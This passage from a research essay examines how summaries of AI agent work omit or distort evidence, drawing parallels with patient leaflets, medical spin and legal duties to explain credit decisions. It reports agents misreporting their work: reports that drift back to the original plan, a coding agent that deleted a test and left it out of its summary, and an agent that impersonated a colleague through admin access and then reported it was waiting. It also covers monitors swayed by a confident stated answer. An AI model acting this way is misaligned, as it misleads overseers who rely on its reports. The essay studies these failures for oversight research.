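where LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that occurs in both sequences in the same order, and |R| is the number of actions in the report. Their "repair" score is C(R, P) − C(R, L), which is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and never runs the tests, but its report describes the original three steps. All three reported steps appear in the plan, but only two appear in the log, so the repair score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

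In general, reports did not resemble the plan more than they resembled the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to the log. These are the cases in which a developer who approved the plan most needs an accurate report. The score is crude because it counts running a test that passes and running one that fails as the same type of action. It also covers only sessions in which the agent had stated a plan.

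The researchers tried and failed to count false claims. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that the rules could not settle, then checked 99 of these judgements by hand. The model had found support for 66 of the claims, but the researchers agreed on only 29 of the 66, and they drew no conclusions from the count. The one-in-eleven figure also relies partly on this model to match claims to actions, so it is approximate. The failed check suggests that an automated monitor can give the agent too much credit even when it has both the report and the log.

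Reports may also lack evidence of an error because the agent ignored that evidence and would leave it out of even an honest account of what it believed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the complete logs of 95 failed runs in which teams of agents had worked together on a task. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those, or about 63% of all the failed runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

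A separate model that reads the whole log could restore the missing evidence, and Wang and colleagues list such independent judges among the controls that would address most of the failures. However, the model that annotated the logs had been told that every run had failed, which makes contradicting evidence easier to spot. The study also had no successful runs for comparison. If successful runs often contain observations that seem to contradict a correct belief, a summariser that reported all of them would raise many false alarms.

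### What summaries leave out

Hedges are easy to cut because a sentence usually reads well without them. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) looked for signs of care in the summaries that accompanied the model's citations. At low reasoning effort, only 19% of summaries between 51 and 100 tokens long expressed caution about what the model knew, and 4% mentioned checking a reference's details. At high effort, about 17% of summaries of that length mentioned checking whether a reference was verifiable, compared with 80% of the longest summaries.

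Short summaries may have dropped these remarks, or the model may have been less careful when it reasoned less. The study could not tell which explanation was right, and an overseer who has only the summary can't either.

A report that drifts back towards the original plan omits the approaches the agent abandoned. A record of these can help even the model itself. In a student project, Shen had models summarise their own attempts at competition mathematics problems and then continue from the summary. The best method kept the record of backtracking and raised accuracy by 11% over the first attempts. A developer who takes over an agent's work can also use a list of what failed.

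The test that a coding agent deleted and left out of its summary is a clear example of an omitted failed check. Summaries can omit warnings too. In 31% of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool detected an error, but no response removed it. A reader of a report that described only the final result of such a run would not learn about the warning.

It is harder to judge whether a summary should include self-corrections. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics questions from three leading models. In 24 of them, reviewers found a correct answer but an error somewhere in the steps, and in some of these the model later corrected its own mistake. A summary of the finished derivation would omit both the mistake and the correction. This is harmless if the reader only wants the answer,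 but someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would want to know how often it makes such mistakes and how reliably it catches them.

The order of events in a log can matter as much as the events themselves. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A manager who read those updates would probably blame an unresponsive colleague, because the agent had caused the problem before it began to wait.

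Long delays between an error and its visible symptom were common. In the median run, the error occurred 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared about two-thirds of the run's length later. A summary that focuses on recent events will often leave out the error.

### What summaries distort

If a model writes in its trace that it only half-remembers a figure, a summary that states the figure as fact is worse than one that leaves it out. Readers may still look up a missing figure, but a definite statement gives them no reason to check.

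A small experiment in the LessWrong post *Oversight of automated research via summarisation* produced a similar distortion. Strong models condensed worked examples of a translation task into short notes for a weaker model. When some of the examples were wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 left out rules for which the evidence conflicted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept stating rules even when half the examples were wrong, and the weaker model could not tell from the notes which rules were based on conflicting evidence. Opus's approach is safer, but a reader still cannot distinguish a disputed rule from one that never came up.

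The same experiment also provides the best argument for summaries. When the examples were sound, Opus's notes of at most 150 tokens helped the weaker model as much as all 100 examples did. The paper concludes that summaries may help people oversee large volumes of automated research, as long as the agents are not scheming.

A summariser can also correct errors in its source without flagging the change. In one experiment, *MatryoshkaThinking* (2025) gave models only incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to summarise the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still reached the correct answer 84.61% of the time, compared with 7.69% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The experiment used only 24 questions, but the difference is large. The researchers welcome this ability because they want more correct answers, but for an overseer it is a distortion because the summary makes the original attempts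 look sound.

A stronger summariser is therefore safer in some respects but not others. Opus was more careful than Sonnet with conflicting evidence, but a model that is good at the task is also more likely to correct mistakes it should report. A provider could reduce this risk by instructing the summariser to report mistakes without correcting them, although a capable model might not always comply.

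A final answer can misrepresent a run even when no summariser is involved. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 runs by one team of agents and found that in 26 of them a provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone who read only that answer would have mistaken a crashed run for a completed one. The count comes from a simple text search, so it does not depend on a language model's judgement.

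### How much a summary adds for its reader

*How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (Algaba, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) examines how much summaries and traces help a reader predict whether a model's answer is correct. It uses an "observability ladder" to compare readers who see different amounts of information. According to Yeadon and colleagues, its main finding is that the added value of summaries and traces varied substantially with the reader's strength and with whether the reader could see the prompt.

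The prompt matters because readers can use it to judge how hard the question is. Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 easy questions right and 10 of 50 hard ones. A reader who sees only the questions can predict success on the easy ones and failure on the hard ones, and will be correct 85% of the time. If summaries raise this to 87%, they add two points. A reader who cannot see the questions can do no better than predict success every time, which is correct 55% of the time. If the same summaries raise that reader to 87%, they add 32 points, perhaps mostly by showing which questions were hard. An evaluation that hides the prompt can therefore make summaries look much more useful for finding errors than they are.

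To avoid this problem, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only what else the reader saw. Eight language models, acting as monitors, checked the physics solutions for errors. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching faulty solutions and passing sound ones, and guessing scores 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.637 without the correct answer and 0.796 with it.

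Nearly all of the improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where the monitors caught 30 percentage points more of the errors. There was no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a faulty step. In one of these, part of the question was whether a certain resonance frequency would go up or down when a mute was put on a violin's bridge. The model correctly answered "down" but argued about amplitude, a different quantity, and knowing the right answer does not help a monitor find that mistake.

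The researchers then told seven of the monitors that a solution's own wrong answer was correct. The monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. Anthropic's Fable 5, a strong monitor, flagged 83% of the faulty solutions without an answer but only 19% when told the wrong answer was correct. A summary that opens with a confident conclusion is weaker evidence than a certified answer, so its effect is probably smaller. But the conclusion swayed these monitors' judgements even though they had every step of the argument, and most summaries give their readers far fewer steps to check.

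This also makes it easy to overrate a summary. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested how much of a trace a model needs to answer questions that combine facts from several documents. With only the last line of the trace, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of accuracy with the full trace, while removing only that line lowered it by 2.9 to 8.5 points. If a developer judged summaries by whether readers could still answer the question, a one-line summary with no reasoning in it would score nearly as well as the whole trace.

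Some models' traces are also easier to check than others'. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) had Phi-3-mini, a small language model, look for incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. It caught about 85% of those by QwQ-32B but only 35% of those by GPT-OSS-120B. The two models may have made different kinds of mistakes, so clarity of writing may not fully explain the gap. When the experimenters inserted the errors themselves, Phi-3-mini caught about the same share for both models (76% and 77%), so a test that used only inserted errors would have missed the difference.

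## Simplified risk information for patients

Many tests of reasoning summaries have used language models as readers. Medicine has much more evidence about human readers, including randomised trials of simplified health information with more than 100,000 participants. In these trials, people who read a shorter text often understand the main points as well as those who read the longer one, and sometimes better. Few of the trials measure what readers of the shorter text can no longer check.

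### Gist and verbatim memory

Much of the case for short health leaflets comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain how people remember information and use it to make decisions. According to the theory, people store information in two forms at once, a verbatim memory of the exact words and figures and a gist memory of the essential meaning. Someone who reads that screening reduces the risk of dying from bowel cancer by 16% may store both that figure and the simpler idea that screening lowers the risk.

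The simplest gist puts something in a category, such as "screening helps". A more detailed gist ranks the options, and a still more detailed one includes how far apart they are. Smith, Wolf and colleagues (2013) write in *The development and testing of a brief ('gist-based') supplementary colorectal cancer screening information leaflet* that people, and older adults in particular, consistently prefer to decide using the simplest gist. They add that people with weak literacy or numeracy often struggle to separate the gist of a long document from its inessential details. A short leaflet can help by presenting the gist without those details.

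When a leaflet gives only the gist, its writer decides what the gist is. A reader who knows only that screening lowers the risk cannot tell whether the reduction is 16% or 1%, and has no figure to compare with the original research.

The theory does not recommend leaving figures out. In *A process for creating data report-back tools to improve equity*, Tomsho, Polka and colleagues (2022) advise giving exact figures together with a plain statement of what they mean, because extracting a gist takes background knowledge. Smith and colleagues did this in their leaflet with phrases such as "most people [98 out of 100]".

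### One risk described three ways

Suppose a drug lowers the ten-year risk of a disease from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The relative risk is the new risk divided by the old one, (1/1,000) / (2/1,000) = 0.5, so the relative reduction is 50%. The absolute reduction is the old risk minus the new one, which is 1 in 1,000. A leaflet could truthfully describe this result in at least three ways.

| Description | What it hides | Another case it would fit |
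|---|---|---|
| The drug halves the risk | How large the risk was to begin with | A fall from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000 |
| One fewer case per 1,000 people | The starting risk, and what share of it the drug removes | A fall from 500 in 1,000 to 499 in 1,000 |
| The disease is rare | Both figures, and whether the drug has any effect | A drug that does nothing |

The difference matters when the drug has side effects. If it causes serious bleeding in 3 people per 1,000, readers can see that it may do more harm than good if they know that it prevents one case per 1,000, but not if they know only that it halves the risk. "Rare" is vaguer still, since one reader may take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. Riera, Latorraca and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 studies and documents in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* and found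 support for giving absolute risks instead of relative ones, counts such as "2 in 1,000" instead of percentages, and numbers instead of words.

Exact figures can also mislead by omission. The 16% for bowel cancer screening is a relative reduction, so even a reader who remembers it does not know how many deaths screening prevents. Adding the absolute reduction would fix this, and would also let the reader find the starting risk by dividing the absolute reduction by the relative one. For the drug, the starting risk is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, or 2 in 1,000.

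None of the three descriptions shows how strong the evidence is. If the researchers gave the drug to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000, the result is based on one case in one group and two in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 people in each group, it would be based on 100 cases and 200, which would be much more convincing. Anyone checking the claim needs to know the group sizes, though patients who trust the leaflet's source may not.

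### Leaflets for bowel cancer screening

England's health service posts home tests for bowel cancer to people aged 60 to 74, who send back stool samples to be checked for blood. In the programme's early years, 61% of people in the least deprived fifth of areas took part, compared with 35% in the most deprived fifth. Smith and colleagues hoped that a simpler leaflet would narrow this gap. They condensed 15 pages of the standard booklet into a four-page leaflet, to be read alongside the booklet.

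They dropped the idea that the test prevents cancer because the evidence for it was unconvincing, which made the leaflet more accurate as well as shorter. They kept the text on follow-up tests to a minimum because it had upset earlier readers, although some people might want to know about those tests before deciding. They also removed the academic references. Few patients would miss these, but a sceptical reader could have used them to check the claims.

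The team then tested the leaflet on 28 people in three rounds, revising it until at least 80% answered each of eight true-or-false questions correctly. In the first round, too few people knew that an abnormal result does not always mean cancer. One participant pointed out that the leaflet implied this without stating it. The researchers added a sentence, but this was not enough, so they revised the text again. Testing with readers can therefore reveal a harmful omission, but only if the test includes a question about it.

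In a later randomised trial, *The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge*, Smith, Raine and colleagues (2014) sent 4,452 people aged 45 to 59 either the booklet alone or the booklet and the leaflet. Of the 964 who replied, 95.2% of those with the leaflet had adequate knowledge, defined as at least five correct answers out of nine, compared with 90.9% of those without it. 75.7% of those with the leaflet and 73.8% of those without it definitely intended to take the test, a difference that chance could explain. Only about a fifth of those contacted replied, and nearly all of them already favoured screening, so the trial had little chance of detecting a change in intentions.

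The answers to individual questions are more useful for thinking about oversight, because a higher overall score can hide a failure to convey a limitation. The leaflet's largest benefit, 7.7 percentage points, was on the question about the age at which people receive the test. It made no difference on the question of whether the test can miss cancer, which 68.5% of people answered correctly with the leaflet and 68.4% without it. This was the least well-known fact in both groups, even though the leaflet included it.

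The ASCEND trials tested whether the leaflet changed screening uptake (Wardle, von Wagner and colleagues, 2016, *Effects of evidence-based strategies to reduce the socioeconomic gradient of uptake*). In November 2012, the screening programme's five regional centres added the leaflet to the standard material on randomly chosen days. Among 163,525 people, it affected neither overall uptake, which was 57.4%, nor the gap in uptake between richer and poorer areas.

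Wardle and colleagues suggest that the leaflet may have failed because it increased the total amount of reading. Another of their trials is consistent with this. It tested a single-page reminder letter, sent on its own to people who had not responded. When the researchers added a banner and a short paragraph restating the offer, the odds of taking part rose by 7% overall and by 11% in the most deprived areas. But they never sent the leaflet without the booklet, so the trials could not show whether it would have worked better alone.

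Uptake is also a poor measure of understanding. In another trial, a line on the invitation showing the support of the recipient's general practice raised the odds of taking part by 7%, though it added no information about the test's benefits or risks.

### Treatment figures and health literacy

Changing how figures look may help less than designers hope. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments. The researchers asked women who had never had breast cancer to imagine choosing, after surgery, between no further treatment, hormone therapy alone, and hormone therapy with chemotherapy.

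In the first experiment, 219 women each saw survival figures as text, a bar chart or an icon array (a grid in which each symbol stands for one person). The format made no significant difference to how well they understood the gist or the exact numbers. More than 80% of each group answered all three gist questions correctly. Women with higher health literacy (the ability to understand and use health information) had 2.66 times the odds of a better gist score, and no format removed this difference. The researchers designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed small ones.

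The second experiment added side effects and compared five formats among 282 women. Women who saw a list of side effects without probabilities rated the risk of hormone therapy at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.4 among those who saw the probabilities in a chart with no further description. Leaving out the numbers made the treatment seem more dangerous, whereas omissions in other settings often make things look better than they are.

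Women who saw no probabilities felt as well informed as the others, with every group averaging 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5. They also did slightly better on three questions about the basic trade-off between survival and side effects. 52% of them answered all three correctly, compared with 35% to 45% in the other groups, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### The case for cutting

There is better evidence that giving people less can help. Van Strien-Knippenberg and colleagues cite a breast cancer treatment study in which people understood an icon array with two options better than displays with four. Smith and colleagues cite a small US trial in which simpler materials, along with support from health professionals, substantially increased bowel cancer screening, although the support may account for much of the increase. The simpler materials replaced the standard ones, whereas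 the English leaflet was added to existing materials.

In the largest trial of shorter consent forms, participants understood them about as well as standard forms. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) reports on 4,229 people joining an international trial of when to start HIV treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 154 clinics and hospitals to use either a standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821. The main question was whether participants knew that chance would decide when they started treatment. This was known by 82.0% of those given the standard form and 80.2% of those given the concise one. After adjusting for differences between sites, the researchers could rule out a loss of 7.5 points, the limit they had set. The median score on all 16 questions was 13 in both groups.

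This is strong evidence that a form can be cut by two-thirds without reducing knowledge of its main points. But staff also discussed the study with participants, and may have filled in what the concise form left out. The standard form's risk section included the risk that someone at home or at work might notice the medicines and discover that the participant had HIV. The concise form's risk section omitted this, though it could have been the most important risk for some participants. Equal scores on 16 questions do not show that no participant needed this information.

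In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of staff by having participants read the forms online. They asked 334 US adults to imagine joining a stroke-prevention trial and gave each person one of three forms. Participants could not look back at the form when answering questions.

| Form | Words | US school grade needed to read it | Average score | Knew the drug's most common risk | Felt well informed |
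|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% | 31.1% | 93.2% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% | 68.2% | 96.2% |
| Short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% | 57.3% | 95.9% |

The medium form did best. It was shorter and more plainly written than the long one, so the trial cannot separate the effects of length and wording. But the medium and short forms were about equally easy to read, which suggests that the short form's lower score came mostly from missing content. Readers of the short form felt as well informed as readers of the other forms, though 14.5% wanted more information about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% of long-form readers.

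Keeping the full version available may not make a short one harmless, because people may read only the short one. Emanuel and colleagues note that people who receive a summary along with a standard consent form routinely ignore the form. The bowel cancer trial was more encouraging, since 80.5% of people with both documents said they had read the booklet, although they may have overstated how much they read.

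### Spin in abstracts

Clinicians often rely on the abstract of a medical paper. Abstracts sometimes contain spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested how much spin affects clinicians. They chose published cancer trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome but had spin in the abstract's conclusion, and rewrote the abstracts to remove it. Half of the 300 clinicians in the study read an original abstract, and the other half read a rewritten one.

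Readers of the originals rated the treatment's likely benefit at 3.6 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for the others. The size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35 points). But these readers were trial authors, trial investigators or reviewers of grant applications, so they should have been hard to mislead.

Much of the spin consisted of omissions. The examples in The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* include failing to identify the main outcome, reporting its results incompletely, leaving out safety data and selecting favourable secondary results. The clinicians rated the treatment more highly when the abstract contained spin, though they seem to have sensed a problem, because they rated those trials as less rigorous. They were also more interested in reading the full paper, which would help if they did so.

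Spin may sway patients more than clinicians. In Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, patients and carers read news stories about drug research. For stories about late-stage randomised trials, the average rating of the treatment's benefit was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. That gap is about three times the one among clinicians who read abstracts, though news stories and abstracts are too different for an exact comparison.

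Spin is still common. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Optimistic wording appeared in 20 trials and selective omission of outcomes in only three, so a check only for omitted outcomes would have missed most of the spin.

### Language models that overgeneralise

Language models can introduce similar problems when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways a summary could make a broader claim than the original: describing a whole category of people instead of those studied, putting a past result in the present tense, and giving a recommendation in place of a finding.

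A summary of a diabetes trial illustrates the first kind. The researchers concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the doses, the time limit and the lack of effect on body mass index. Its claim about safety does not appear in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote.

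To measure how often this happened, they calculated

overgeneralisation = (summaries with a broad conclusion − originals with one) / all originals.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. When told to avoid inaccuracies, LLaMA 3.3 produced 93 summaries with a broad conclusion, 73 more than the abstracts, which gave it a score of 73%. Across prompts, the scores for LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek ranged from 26% to 73%. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

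These percentages include some harmless changes. For example, changing a trial's finding that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats to "does not" in the summary counts as a broader claim, but would mislead few readers. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

A paper can be condensed without broadening its claims. Summaries that medical experts wrote for a journal's digest were not significantly broader than the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. Asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled those odds overall, compared with simply asking for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its score fell from 11% to 4%.

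Models can also pass on spin from the source. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that language models were more susceptible than clinicians to spin in cancer abstracts. The models could identify spin accurately when asked, but still carried it over into plain-language summaries. An automated monitor might likewise be able to detect a misleading claim but repeat it when instructed only to summarise.

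### AI-simplified medical records

Several recent studies have tested AI-simplified records on patients, and some have counted the errors. In 2025, Philipp Prucker and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich gave 100 cancer patients their standard CT scan reports and gave another 100 patients reports simplified by a language model. The simplification lowered the required reading level from US grade 13.7 to 8.9, according to The ASCO Post. Radiologists found omissions in 7% of the simplified reports, factual errors in 6% and inappropriate additions in 3%.

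According to ecancer's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports*, specialists reviewed the simplified reports and corrected them where necessary, so patients never saw most of these mistakes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether patients would notice an omission.

The error rate is similar across the wider research. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their own understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for simplified reports and 2.16 for the originals. Errors occurred in 7.2% of simplified reports and clinically significant errors in 0.9%, though the second figure comes from only two studies. Simplification also made some reports longer, so a text can lose information without getting shorter.

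Other researchers have tested understanding directly instead of asking people to rate it. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, people answered 82.2% of questions correctly after reading simplified records, compared with 62.2% for the originals. The gain was smallest for pathology reports, where it was not statistically significant. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* reports that AI-written letters increased readers' recall of key medication points from 50.8% to 66.9%, which still left about a third of the points unrecalled.

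A summary can make readers more confident than its quality justifies. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 98% of patients felt confident that they understood the AI summary, compared with 26% for the original report. But radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the findings very or extremely well.

The error rate also depends on the model. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* found potentially harmful errors in 10% of simplifications by Mixtral-8x22B and 8.3% of those by Llama-3-70b, but none in those by GPT-4o. Besides omitting relevant findings, a model might play them down, for example by wrongly calling a tumour "small".

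### Choosing a treatment and finding a fault

Patients use health information to make a choice, so they can safely ignore any detail that would not affect it. For example, someone who would take a free home test for any worthwhile reduction in risk does not need to know whether the reduction is 16% or 14%. Overseers, however, use explanations to find faults, so an auditor checking the 16% figure needs the number of deaths in each group of the original trials.

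It is also easier to predict what patients will need to know than what overseers will. Smith and colleagues could ask experts which facts mattered for a decision about screening, put those facts first and test whether readers had understood them. Someone summarising an AI explanation for an overseer usually cannot do this, because the error the overseer needs to catch is still unknown.

Patients who read simplified risk information can usually rely on someone who has seen more. A doctor can still read the full CT report if the patient's version leaves out a finding, and an ethics committee reviews a medical study before participants receive the consent form. An overseer who approves an AI agent's work from a summary, however, may be the last person to check that work.

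The spin trials are closer to oversight than the leaflet trials because the clinicians had to assess a claim that might be misleading. But they were rating a treatment, not searching for errors, a task closer to that of clinicians judging faulty AI advice in experiments. The radiologists in Munich did an overseer's job when they checked the simplified reports.

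## Legal duties to explain in brief and plain terms

The law requires lenders that refuse credit and employers that describe a pension plan to give people a short account that meets a minimum standard, so they have less freedom than the writer of a health leaflet to choose what to leave out. Some such standards specify what the account must contain, while others, mostly from cases about secret evidence, specify what the reader must be able to do with it.

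### An explanation that contradicted the decision

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. The credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. But according to the Viennese court that later heard the case, this information showed very good credit standing.

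That court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that result in the same value. To let her check the explanation, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain to a person, in a concise and intelligible form, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because the person could not readily understand either. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it.

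The word "actually" makes this a requirement of faithfulness as well as comprehensibility. A company cannot comply by describing a tidy process it did not use. The Court added that if the real assessment of CK differed from the result she was told, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

The Court also suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Suppose that she scored 48 when the pass mark was 50, that another €300 of monthly income would have added two points, and that living in a different district would have added six. "You would have passed with €300 more a month" is short, true and useful, but it leaves out the larger effect of her address. The judgment would require the company to tell her that it had used her address, but a company that chose the income example might never have to reveal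 how much the address counted.

The Viennese court had also asked whether an explanation must contain enough for the person to check that it is true, warning that companies could otherwise provide incorrect information. The Court of Justice did not require this. People can check their own data under another part of the same right of access. If a company argues that a fuller explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

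This is a sensible arrangement because it gives the person a readable version and lets an institution see the full one. But the institution usually gets involved only after someone complains, and a person given a plausible but false explanation may see no reason to complain.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person relies on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, are exempt.

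The organisation that uses the system, not the developer, owes this explanation. The developer's job is to supply that organisation with instructions containing the information it needs. A bank that buys a scoring system can therefore explain only as much as the developer's documentation allows, so information can also get lost between the developer and the bank.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as employment and credit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the exact date as 2 December. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter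 III, and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. The postponement therefore may not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

On a literal reading, the Article 86 right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. A bank could argue that the provisions defining a high-risk system are in the postponed part of the Act, so there are no systems for Article 86 to apply to yet. The developer's duty to supply instructions is also postponed. Until a court or an official guideline settles whether Article 86 already applies, people would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027. The GDPR right applies in the meantime.

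### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for rejecting credit applicants for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to request them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the rule's text as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum.

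The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains how to choose the reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered and must include every principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the notice must include it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. This guideline has much the same effect as the limit on the length of a LIME explanation, but the commentary gives no evidence for that number.

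Lenders may choose the reasons in more than one way. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Another uses the average among all applicants. The commentary accepts both, as well as any method that gives substantially similar results. Here is an invented example for someone who failed:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Average among all applicants |
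|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 15 | 25 | 27 |
| Time in current job | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| Income | 20 | 26 | 34 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 13 | 25 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant fell furthest short on debt (10 points) and time in the job (8). Compared with all applicants, they fell furthest short on the age of their oldest account (15) and income (14). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore send either of two notices with no reasons in common. The first is probably more useful to someone who wants to pass next time, because it compares them with people near the pass mark.

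Both methods start from the points an applicant earned for each factor. That suits a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points, but not a model in which factors interact. Suppose everyone starts with 100 points and needs 75 to pass. A high credit card balance subtracts 20 points. Recently moving home or changing jobs subtracts nothing on its own, but the two together subtract 30. Someone with all three features scores 50 and fails.

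If the lender splits the 30 points equally between the move and the new job, each accounts for 15 lost points and the card balance accounts for 20. A lender giving only one reason in the notice would then list the card balance. But paying off the card would raise the score only to 70, which still fails. Someone with the same card balance and only one of the other two features would score 80 and pass. A lender that ranked the factors by the effect of changing each one separately would therefore put the card balance last.

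Listing all three factors would help, but it would not tell the applicant that two of them matter only in combination. When a model has hundreds of interacting factors, a list of four leaves out most combinations, and which factors appear in the notice can depend on how the lender divides up their combined effects. The applicant cannot tell that another method would have produced a different list. A combination may also affect one group of people far more than others, even if none of its factors looks suspicious on its own.

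A notice may also be too brief to expose a simple mistake in the data. The CFPB commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. If the lender's records wrongly show that the applicant moved in two months ago instead of twelve years ago, that phrase will not reveal the error. "Two months at your current address" would, and it is hardly any longer. Some reasons do expose errors without further detail. For example, an applicant who has never missed a payment will know something is wrong if the notice refers to overdue debts.

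### The guidance that still applies

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told enforcement agencies that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when its complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms if those reasons did not accurately describe the real ones.

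The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* identifies three major changes, none of which concerns the reasons in refusal notices. One is the agency's position that the Act does not prohibit neutral-looking practices merely because they affect protected groups more severely.

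The duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains in both the regulation and the commentary in late 2026. A lender still breaks the rule if it ticks the nearest box on a form knowing that the box does not describe the real reason. But the official statement that complexity is no defence is gone, and some of the pressure to find out what a complicated model is doing may be gone too.

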